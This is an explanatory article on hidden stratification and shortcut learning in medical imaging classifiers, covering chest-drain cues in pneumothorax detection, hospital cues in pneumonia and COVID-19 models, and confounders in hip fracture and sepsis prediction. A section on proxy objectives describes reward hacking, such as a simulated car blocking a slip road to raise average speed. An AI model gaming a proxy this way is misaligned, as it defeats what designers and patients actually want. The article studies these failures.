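# Hidden stratification in medical AI as evidence about proxy reward failure

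## Labels, scores and patients the average leaves out

Hidden stratification is a problem in machine learning, most familiar from medical imaging, in which one label covers several distinct groups of cases and a model performs much worse on some groups than on others. Nobody has recorded which group each case belongs to, so the model's overall score doesn't show the difference. The models are mostly classifiers, programs that take in a patient's data, often an X-ray or a scan, and return the probability of a given condition. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 1,247 AI-assisted medical devices by May 2025.

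Developers train a medical classifier to improve a score that only stands in for what doctors and patients want. Other AI systems also learn from proxies, and sometimes learn the wrong thing.

### From an X-ray to a test score

CheXNet, a chest X-ray classifier from Stanford University, was built in the usual way, starting from a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays of 30,805 patients (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017). Each image came with 14 labels. Each label is a recorded yes-or-no answer to whether the image shows a particular finding, such as pneumonia, an enlarged heart or pneumothorax (a collapsed lung, with air in the space around it).

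Software produced those labels from the radiologists' written reports, without anyone going back to the images. Wang, Peng and colleagues, who built the first version of the collection at the US National Institutes of Health, describe the method in *ChestX-ray8* (2017). The software searched for disease names, then used hand-written grammar rules to discard mentions of diseases that the radiologist had ruled out or doubted. A report that described the lungs as clear of both pneumothorax and fluid would count as negative for both. On a separate set of reports annotated by hand, 90% of the software's labels were right, and it found 91% of the labels the annotators had given.

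That check compares labels with reports, but reports describe images incompletely. A radiologist may write only "no change", or skip a finding that the referring doctor already knows about. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, looked at 50 images for each label and found that most labels were 10 to 30 percentage points less reliable than the original documentation indicated. The worst was "emphysema", a lung disease. In 86% of the images with that label, the reviewing radiologist saw air trapped under the skin, a different condition with a similar name.

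During training, the network outputs 14 probabilities for each image, one per finding, and a formula called the loss measures how far they are from the labels. If the label for a finding is "yes" and the network gives it probability p, the loss is −log p; if the label is "no", it is −log(1 − p). For a "yes", a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.30. Rajpurkar and colleagues added up the losses for all 14 findings and used a standard optimisation procedure to adjust the network's weights, 16 images at a time, to reduce the total. The total doesn't account for danger, so missing a collapsed lung that will kill the patient by evening adds as much to the loss as missing one that a surgeon has already treated, if the network gives both the same probability.

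A network can memorise its training images, so a low loss on them is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. Rajpurkar and colleagues therefore split the collection at random, with no patient in more than one part. They trained on 70%, used 10% to choose among versions of the network, and kept 20% as a test set. On the test set, CheXNet beat the best published results for all 14 findings, with a score of 0.8887 for pneumothorax.

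### What the scores measure

That 0.8887 is an AUC, one of several standard measures that *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) defines for clinicians. To illustrate these measures, suppose a model reads the X-rays of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have lung cancer. It flags 185 people, 95 with cancer and 90 without.

Sensitivity is the share of sick people whom the model flags, here 95 out of 100, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are sick, 95 out of 185, or 51%. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom the model does not flag, 810 out of 900, or 90%. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 90.5%, but a program that never flagged anybody would reach 90%. Bissoto and colleagues trained a classifier for enlarged hearts that had an accuracy of 0.87 but a sensitivity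 of 0.47, so it missed more than half of the enlarged hearts.

All of these figures depend on the threshold at which a probability counts as a flag. AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen sick person a higher probability than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

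Now suppose that 95 of the 100 cancers grow slowly and five are aggressive, so that any delay shortens the patient's life. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon, in *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, describe a case of this kind, in which a doctor and an AI system have the same sensitivity and very different consequences. With invented counts it could look like this:

| | Slow-growing cancers found (of 95) | Aggressive cancers found (of 5) | Sensitivity |
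|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 90 | 5 | 95% |
| Model | 94 | 1 | 95% |

The doctor has learned over years to fear the rare kind and looks for it in every film. The model's training data contained few examples of it, and the loss added no extra penalty for missing one. If a study reported only the last column, the doctor and the model would appear equally good.

AUC hides such a group in the same way. When every cancer is compared with the same healthy people, the overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for each kind of cancer, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose 95% of cancers are slow-growing and 5% are aggressive, and a model has an AUC of 0.95 on the slow-growing ones and 0.55, barely above guessing, on the aggressive ones. Its overall AUC is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.93. That is only 0.02 lower than its AUC on the slow-growing cancers, although the model fails almost completely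 on the patients who most need the test.

### Hidden stratification and its four causes

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues named this problem in medical imaging. They defined hidden stratification as the presence in the data of "unrecognized subsets of cases" that may affect a model's training, its measured performance and, most importantly, patient outcomes. The label "lung cancer", for instance, covers solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edge, which look different and can need different treatment. A hidden subgroup is one such set of cases, not identified in the records that developers use for training and testing. The term "stratification" comes from genetics, where unrecognised variation within a population makes it harder to find the genes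 behind a disease.

Epidemiologists have known about a related problem, called spectrum effects, for decades. In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that a study can misrepresent a diagnostic test if it includes too narrow a range of sick or healthy people. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test tried out at an antenatal clinic. Most women there are either well into a pregnancy or not pregnant, so the test looks better than it would among women in the first days of pregnancy. The same paper describes a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 97% in a study that compares infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with people attending its orthopaedic clinic, but 72% and 92% in the general population. For a family doctor who expects one patient in ten to have the infection, a positive result means a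 78% chance of infection by the study's figures and 50% by the general population's.

A reader concerned about a spectrum effect can at least look up who took part in the study, but hidden subgroups share one label within one test set and may not appear in any table.

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues proposed four reasons a model might do worse on one subgroup than on another. In a 2020 conference paper, they tested two of them on CIFAR-100, a standard set of 60,000 photographs in 20 broad classes, each made up of five narrower ones. They trained a network on the broad labels alone, then measured its accuracy on each narrow class. Accuracy on the worst narrow class could trail that of its broad class by more than 30 percentage points. When they shuffled the narrow labels at random, the variance between groups shrank by two thirds on average, so chance alone does not explain the gaps.

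A network learns less about subclasses that are rare in its training data. The researchers removed three quarters of the dolphin photographs from the training set, and accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%. Accuracy on the broad class, marine mammals, fell only from 69% to 65%.

Wrong labels within a subgroup make it harder for the network to learn that subgroup. Randomly mislabeling a quarter of the mountain photographs lowered accuracy on mountains by 17 points and on the broad class by five. In medicine the errors may well cluster in particular subgroups, because radiologists often leave findings they consider unimportant out of their reports.

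Some cases are harder to see because their features are subtle. Fluid around a lung collects at the base when the patient stands and shows up as a dense patch, but it spreads into a faint veil when the patient lies down. Ordinary training tends to produce a model that does well on the easier images, taken with the patient standing.

A **spurious cue** is a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not evidence of the condition. Models that rely on one often fail when it is missing. For example, a copy of CheXNet recognised collapsed lungs much better when the image also showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat them.

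### Where shortcuts come in

Only the last of these causes involves a spurious cue. Shortcut learning occurs when a model comes to rely on such a cue because doing so lowers the training error. In medical imaging, the cue may be a hospital's own marker on the film, a difference in image resolution, or a demographic trait that happens to correlate with the disease, according to *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026).

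In statistics, "spurious" describes a correlation without a causal link. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found that only 12 used a causal definition. The others mostly called a correlation spurious because it seemed irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, differed from what a person would use, or did harm. A spurious cue need not be a coincidence. Chest drains are used to treat collapsed lungs, for example, so the two will continue to appear together.

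In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) isolated the mechanism in a toy example by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that followed this pattern, but no better than guessing once the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned position and ignored shape. A test set from the same source as the training set cannot show which rule the network learned, since position and shape both give the right answer on every picture in it.

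Hidden stratification and shortcut learning therefore overlap but are not the same. A model can look for all the right signs of cancer and still miss a rare type, which is hidden stratification with no shortcut. In the stars and moons example, the network relied purely on a shortcut, yet the original test pictures contained no subgroup on which it failed. In their popular account of hidden stratification, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon name rarity, poor labels and subtle features as the three main factors behind poor performance. They do not list spurious cues, although they report the chest drain result. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because extra examples of a rare tumour may help a model that has seen too few, but more X-rays with the same misleading cue will not correct a shortcut.

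### Proxy and true objectives

AI safety researchers distinguish a model's true objective from its proxy objective. The true objective is what the designers want. For a medical classifier, that is correct decisions, weighted by what they mean for patients. Because the true objective is hard to measure, designers train or select the model on a proxy objective, which they can measure. Much of this vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. In that setting, the proxy objective is called the proxy reward.

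*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives an example from road traffic. In a simulation, a learning program controlled one of the cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The true objective was a short journey for everybody, and the proxy reward was high average speed. When the program used a small neural network, the car merged and slowed the others a little. With larger networks, the car stopped on the slip road. Average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to brake, but average journey time also rose because the people in the stopped car were stuck.

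Reward misspecification is a mismatch of this kind, in which worse behaviour can score as high as better behaviour, or higher. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a proxy ranking behaviours differently from the true objective. In reward hacking, a system exploits the mismatch by gaining proxy reward through behaviour that lowers the true objective or fails to serve it, as the parked car did. The system need not break any rule. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that it is often optimising the objective exactly as the designers specified it.

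CheXNet had proxies as well. The training procedure lowered a loss, and the researchers judged the result by its AUC. Neither measures how much a given mistake matters to the patient. Sensitivity has the same defect, which is how the doctor and the model in the cancer example could tie at 95%. A classifier doesn't try out actions as the simulated driving program does, so whether its shortcuts belong in the same category as the parked car needs a separate argument. The medical case looks worse in one respect. Anyone watching the simulated road could see the car standing still, but a test set with the same labels and mix of patients as the training set can repeat the original error, so a good score can hide the wrong behaviour as well as reward it.

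## The collapsed lung detector that recognised the treatment

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, can happen for no obvious reason, or after an injury, an infection or a medical procedure. Some forms lead to respiratory failure and circulatory collapse if untreated, according to *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology*. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, which lets out the air around the lung and shows up on every chest X-ray taken while it is in place.

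Hospitals want an automatic detector for patients whose X-rays are still waiting for a radiologist. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed. Taylor, Mielke and Mongan (2018), in *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, set out to build such a detector because images can wait in long worklists and treatment depends on someone reading them. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, found that reports on X-rays showing a pneumothorax took an hour and a half on average at a Munich hospital, although an experienced radiologist needs only a minute or two to read such an X-ray.

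### The scores with and without a drain

In 2020, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a copy of CheXNet that another researcher had trained by the original procedure. The classifier is a DenseNet-121, a standard image-recognition network with 121 layers. Its data came from the National Institutes of Health collection described above, usually known as CXR-14. The collection has more than three images per patient on average, so a patient with a drain may well appear several times.

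A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothoraces in the test set as drained or undrained, and the researchers scored the model on each group.

| Pneumothoraces | AUC | Sensitivity at 50% specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0.94 | not given |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
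| Without a drain | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

According to the paper, 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain. An AUC of 0.77 for those without a drain means that the model ranked an untreated pneumothorax below an X-ray with no pneumothorax 23% of the time, compared with 6% for one with a drain. A hospital that bought the model for its overall AUC of 0.87 would get 0.77 for the untreated patients it wanted to find.

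### An average that does not add up

If the researchers compared both groups with the same controls (X-rays without a pneumothorax), the overall AUC should be the weighted average of the two, as in the cancer example above. That average is 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.906, but the paper reports 0.87, and rounding accounts for at most 0.01 of the difference. The reported overall sensitivity is also lower than the weighted average, at 0.94 instead of 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.96. The paper doesn't explain either discrepancy.

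Both averages come out about right if roughly 60% of the pneumothoraces had drains, and a later count supports a similar figure. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, used hand-made drain labels for the collection's official test set, in which 1,692 of 2,665 pneumothoraces (63%) had a drain. With that share, the weighted averages are 0.88 for the AUC and 0.94 for the sensitivity. The 2020 study may have used a different test set, so the match is only suggestive.

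The 80% may have come from earlier work. When Oakden-Rayner checked 50 X-rays with the pneumothorax label in 2019, 80% of them had a drain. The label was right for 90% of all 50 and for 60% of those without a drain. The same three numbers appear in the 2020 paper, where 0.90 and 0.60 are positive predictive values for the model. Perhaps the paper reported figures about the labels in a small sample as results for the classifier, but that is a guess based on the matching numbers. The main finding is based on the two subgroup AUCs, which are unaffected either way, but the positive predictive values deserve less trust.

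### From treatment to cue

The usual explanation for the gap is that the network learned to recognise drains. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) trace the problem to timing, as many of the X-rays in the popular collections were taken after treatment.

After a doctor finds a pneumothorax and inserts a drain, the patient has more X-rays to check on the lung, and the drain appears in all of them. The radiologist's reports still mention the pneumothorax, so the labelling software keeps marking the images as positive. If the lung has mostly re-expanded in one of these images, the drain may be the most obvious feature that could predict the label.

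Real proportions give an idea of how much a network can gain from detecting drains. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues, 2022) describes 6,258 Munich X-rays of patients lying down. Drains appeared in 73% of the 1,476 images with a pneumothorax and in 13% of the 4,782 without. Suppose a network trained on such images could detect drains and nothing else. It would do best by giving a pneumothorax probability of 63% to every image with a drain and 9% to every image without. Its average loss would be 0.39, compared with 0.55 if it gave every image the same 24%, and its AUC would be 0.80.

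Drains are also easy for a model to learn to detect. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, a 2026 study of AI coding agents, reports that an agent designed a drain detector that trained in 30 minutes on a single graphics card and found every drain in its test set, with an accuracy of 97.1%. The edge of a partly collapsed lung is a faint line by comparison, and radiologists commonly miss it when the pneumothorax is small. Boland and colleagues describe a general tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest feature that works, which here would be the drain.

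As with the stars and moons, a test set from the same source does not expose the problem, and a network that relies on drains scores better on that test set. Developers who choose among versions of a network by that score may well keep the one that relies on drains most.

### Other explanations for the gap

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not test this account. They compared performance on two groups of patients that differ in more than whether they had a drain. They noted that small untreated pneumothoraces are subtle, which could exaggerate the performance gap. Doctors may also monitor a pneumothorax without draining it, an option that Rueckel and colleagues list alongside drainage and surgery. The undrained group therefore probably includes small collapses that a doctor had already found. This also complicates the clinical story, because patients without a drain are not always undiagnosed.

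Wrong labels alone could produce a gap. If only 60% of the undrained "pneumothoraces" in the test set really were pneumothoraces, as in the 2019 sample, a perfect detector would rank the real ones correctly every time and the other 40% no better than chance. Its AUC would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, barely above the model's 0.77. But the 60% comes from about ten images, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

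Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) found the same gap in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, using networks trained on CheXpert, a separate collection of 224,314 chest X-rays. Two data science students labelled drains by hand until they had 300 pneumothoraces with drains. Each test used 300 pneumothoraces and 300 controls without drains. With 24,000 training images, the AUC was 0.85 when all the pneumothoraces had drains, 0.77 when none did, and 0.81 when half did. This time, the score for the mixed set is the average of the other two. On test images from CXR-14, which came from a different hospital, the same networks scored 0.81, 0.66 and 0.74.

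Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues took these results to confirm that networks memorise drains as a shortcut. Their design can't establish that, because none of their controls had a drain. A network that relied only on the lungs, and detected the drained collapses more easily because they were larger, would have produced the same pattern.

### Controls with drains

A network that relies on drains should give a high probability of pneumothorax to a patient who has a drain but no pneumothorax. Rudolph and colleagues could check this with CheXNet because medical students had recorded drains in the Munich images, both with and without pneumothorax. The students had also identified and measured each pneumothorax from the image, with a radiology trainee reviewing doubtful cases, so the labels contain no errors from report-reading software. The ranges below cover three sizes of pneumothorax, defined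 by the width of the gap between lung and chest wall.

| Patients with a pneumothorax | Controls | CheXNet's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Without a drain | With a drain | 0.48–0.59 |
| All | All | 0.72–0.82 |
| With a drain | Without a drain | 0.80–0.88 |

When only the controls had drains, CheXNet did little or no better than guessing. Its AUC was 0.55 even for the largest collapses, those with gaps of more than two centimetres. If the model failed only because undrained collapses tend to be small, it should have detected these large ones easily.

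CheXNet had still learned something about lungs. A network that used only drains would score 1 in the bottom row and 0 in the top row, where it would rank every control above every patient. CheXNet's results lie between those extremes, as they would if evidence from the lung and evidence from the drain roughly cancelled each other out.

The top and bottom rows differ in both patients and controls, so some of the difference between them could still come from the patients. Rueckel and colleagues varied the two separately, using images from the same Munich source and two prototype detectors. When they kept the same pneumothorax images but replaced controls without drains with controls that had them, the AUC fell for nearly every size of collapse. The pneumothoraces can't have become harder to see, so this drop is much stronger evidence that the detectors relied on drains than the original gap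 was.

The Munich comparisons have weaknesses. Patients with drains differ from other patients in many ways, and some of the drained controls may have had a little air left that the X-ray did not show. But air that is invisible on the image should not raise the output of a detector that relies on the lung's appearance. A drain might also raise a network's output simply because it looks like a lung edge, without the network having learned that drains and pneumothoraces occur together. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* lists tubes, along with skin folds and rib edges, as common sources of false alarms. The comparisons don't show whether the network confused drains with lung edges or learned to associate drains with pneumothoraces, and it may have done both.

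Doctors' results on drain-free images also count against the idea that undrained collapses are simply too hard to see. Rudolph and colleagues compared CheXNet with doctors on 563 upright X-rays from an emergency unit, none showing a tube or other foreign material. CheXNet's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.72, compared with 0.84 for the combined reading of three trainee doctors from outside radiology and 0.96 for that of three radiology trainees. Senior radiologists set the correct answers from the same X-rays, which may have inflated the radiology trainees' score, but doctors could evidently see the signs.

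### Detectors with little or no gap

Some later detectors do well on X-rays without drains. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial system trained on labels for 124 findings, including drains. Its AUC for an ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981 on the whole test set and 0.986 on the X-rays without drains. For tension pneumothorax, an especially dangerous form, the figures were 0.997 and 0.998.

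Seah and colleagues suggest that the detailed labels protected the system. Training a network to report drains as a separate finding should help it distinguish them from collapsed lungs. The largest drop, to 0.968, came in patients who were not upright, and posture was the only characteristic they examined that the training labels omitted. This supports their explanation only weakly, because pneumothoraces are also harder to see in such patients. The company that sells the system funded the study and employed most of the researchers. Only 65 of the ordinary pneumothoraces had no drain, and the test images came from the same population as the training images.

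Developers can also exclude images with chest drains from the data. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* describes two detectors built without any such images, and both had AUCs above 0.94.

Rueckel and colleagues kept images with drains in the training data but changed the training signal. Experts outlined the edge of the collapsed lung in every training image with a pneumothorax, so the network had to learn where the collapse was as well as whether there was one. An earlier prototype, with outlines for only about half of those images, had an AUC of 0.60 on undrained pneumothoraces and 0.77 on drained ones. The final version scored 0.83 and 0.89. It had also trained on images from more hospitals, including a few images from Munich, so the outlines may not explain all of the improvement. Still, images of undrained pneumothoraces evidently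 contain enough information for a network to do much better than CheXNet did.

A small gap between scores with and without drains can mislead as much as a large one. Pedersen and colleagues studied MedCLIP, a model trained on both X-rays and medical text, by attaching simple classifiers to its image-processing layers. On CXR-14, the AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. They had split both the pneumothorax cases and the controls by whether a drain was present. If each score compares cases only with controls that have the same drain status, a drain can't help the model rank cases above controls, so even a model that relied heavily on drains could show almost no gap. The drain labels for the controls were also poor. They came from another classifier, which had missed a drain in three of the five images that the researchers inspected.

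Pedersen and colleagues therefore also measured how confident the attached classifiers were at each depth of the network. Confidence rose sharply in the later layers, where Boland and colleagues had seen the effects of small artificial cues. Pedersen and colleagues took this as a sign of a shortcut. But the edge of a lung is also a small local feature and might produce the same rise.

Researchers have also recently tried to measure reliance more directly. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, compare the image regions that matter to three models: the model being tested, one trained on data in which the cue no longer predicts the label, and one trained to recognise the cue itself. If the tested model's ranking of regions resembles the cue detector's more than the balanced model's, it is probably using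 the cue. Their medical experiments concerned the patient's sex, so they don't provide a result for drains. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) does study drains, but it controls the training data instead, with a drain in 75% of the pneumothorax cases.

The cleanest test would be to edit the drain out of an X-ray, or into one, and rerun the network. The lung would be unchanged, so any difference in the output would have to come from the drain or from traces of the editing. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues planned to develop such edits, possibly with image-generating models, but were unsure how well those models could represent medical images.

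## Other documented cases and how each was found

Researchers have found similar faults in models for pneumonia, COVID-19, hip fractures, sepsis and skin cancer. Some misleading cues came from the hospital that took the image, some from decisions staff had already made about the patient, and some from ink, lettering or the scanner. Most of these models did well on an ordinary test set, and only a different kind of test showed what they relied on.

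### Hospitals and image archives

CheXNet's developers tested it on patients from the same hospital that supplied its training images. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) investigated whether such a network would work elsewhere. They believed nobody had studied this for X-rays. They retrained the network on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested it on 3,807 X-rays from Indiana.

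The pneumonia label applied to 34.2% of the X-rays at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai probably had sicker patients, since most of its images came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to move to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's labelling software also counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

| Test images | AUC of the network trained on both hospitals |
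|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH mixed | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

Differences between the hospitals may explain why the network did better on the mixture than on either part. In the mixed set, nearly three quarters of the pairs that AUC compares consist of a pneumonia patient from Mount Sinai and a patient without pneumonia from NIH. A program that uses only the hospital where each image was taken ranks all of those pairs correctly. It ties on pairs from the same hospital, and each tie counts as half. Zech and colleagues added a program of this kind after an outside review of their analysis, and it had an AUC of 0.861 without using anything from the images.

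The network did no worse in Indiana, where its AUC was 0.815, than it did within Mount Sinai or NIH, so the 0.931 is the score that needs explaining. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays had the pneumonia label, so the true AUC there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.89.

Some of the inflation comes from the test set alone. A network trained only at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH, but 0.862 on a test set mixing the two. To test whether training also contributed, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, 5% of them with pneumonia overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on the mixed test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683. A developer choosing among these networks by their mixed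 test scores would have picked the one that scored lowest in Indiana.

Another network, trained to identify the hospital an image came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that contribute most to a network's output, highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. On average, almost three quarters of the regions in an NIH image were each enough on their own to identify the hospital, so covering the token would not have solved the problem.

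A network could also tell Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department, without error in 6,254 portable X-rays. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers only understood how the network told them apart when they looked through the images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with the colours inverted, so that air looked white.

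A model can detect a hospital without relying on it to make predictions. Achara and colleagues cite work on clinical models that often encode a patient's age or sex without making unfair predictions as a result. Here, the experiment with different pneumonia rates connects detection to reliance, because the internal score rose as the hospital became more informative.

*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a classifier trained not to use one such cue, whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. This classifier did better on another hospital's images than an ordinary one, which suggests that the ordinary one had been using the cue.

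The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme version of the same problem. Many teams took their positive images from one archive and their negative images from another, so any difference between the archives predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this set-up in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They used 408 positive images, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and took their negatives from the much larger NIH collection. Their networks did well on new images from the same two archives but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

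DeGrave and colleagues considered less serious explanations for the gap. It remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. They made this check because images in journals probably show clearer signs of the disease than routine ones, so the two sets might pose different tasks. Using simpler networks did not close the gap either.

They then edited the images, which the chest drain studies had not done. When they swapped the left/right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray, the network's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose about a million-fold for the negative one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these lowered the odds for the positive image as much, and only four raised the odds for the negative image as much. Moving the patient's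 shoulders to the top of a negative image also raised the odds, because the positive images tended to have that framing. These edits are strong evidence about the individual images, but they don't show how large the effect is in a typical one.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and vice versa. The networks changed the markers and borders, but they also made the lungs cloudier or clearer, so the data contained real signs of disease that a classifier could learn.

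Even the performance that remained on the Spanish X-rays may not have come from detecting signs of disease. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-rays in both collections. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both places, a network that relies on it will pass a test at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

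*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) addressed the same problem by searching the datasets for cues. Its detectors were trained to separate positive from negative images using only sharpness or contrast. They succeeded on COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, and failed on three collections assembled by medical professionals. The failures suggest that sharpness and contrast are not shortcuts in those three collections, but the detectors did not test for markers, shoulders or any other cue.

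A model's performance can fall on new data for reasons other than a shortcut, even when the data come from the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) trained a COVID-19 classifier with an AUC of 0.76 on its own test set and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, which included patients from almost a year later. The disease, the patients or the quality of the labels could have changed in that time. Still, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, shortcut learning is a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models.

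### Traces of earlier care

In the pneumonia and COVID-19 studies, the problem came from combining data from different sources. A single hospital's records can also mislead a model, because staff treat patients differently when they suspect something serious. They may send these patients to a particular department, mark their scans as urgent or order more tests.

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai health system, 3% of which showed a fracture. Models given only the images could predict fracture with an AUC of 0.78. They could also predict all 19 other variables tested, including the scanner model (AUC 1.00) and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). Another model used no images, only facts about how the hospital handled the case, such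 as the department and the scanner, and predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89.

To find out what the image model relied on, the researchers changed the test set, matching each of 207 images with a fracture to one without a fracture from the most similar patient they could find. If fractures are equally common on every scanner in the test set, identifying the scanner no longer helps a model predict them, but a model that detects the broken bone should still do well.

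| How the researchers picked images without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar scanner, department and other details of care | 0.52 |

By the last row, the model's predictions were no better than chance. Researchers sometimes match only on age and sex, which would have made the model appear sound.

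The result is weaker evidence about fracture detectors in general than it may seem. Badgeley and colleagues wanted to train many models quickly, so they used a network trained on everyday photographs, shrank the X-rays to 299 by 299 pixels and reduced each one to ten numbers. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of those ten numbers. Reducing the images this way was unlikely to preserve signs of a hairline crack, but it kept almost all of the scanner's effect on the image.

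They also applied the matching test to an earlier hip fracture network by Gale and colleagues in Australia, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. That network had about twice as many training images, and 12% of its images showed fractures. It cropped each image to the hip joint, which removes cues at the edges, and kept the joint at much higher resolution. The test was easier because the patients' records had fewer variables to match on, but an AUC of 0.99 suggests that the network relied little, if at all, on the variables they could match.

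A model that relies on such cues can mislead a doctor even when its predictions are good. Suppose a doctor knows that a patient fell yesterday and treats the model's output as independent evidence drawn from the X-ray. If the output already reflects the fall, the doctor counts the fall twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's output with patient data as though the two were independent. The combination had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the images and patient data together.

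The problem extends beyond images and neural networks to the prediction of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Epic Sepsis Model, from a large supplier of medical record software, uses a fairly simple statistical formula to turn a patient's record into a risk score every 20 minutes. Hospitals want an alert before staff notice the sepsis, but the record includes the staff's own actions, such as ordering antibiotics. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) studied 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria.

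The researchers took the highest score from each stay, then repeated the analysis with earlier and earlier cut-offs.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until clinicians first acted, if that was earlier | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

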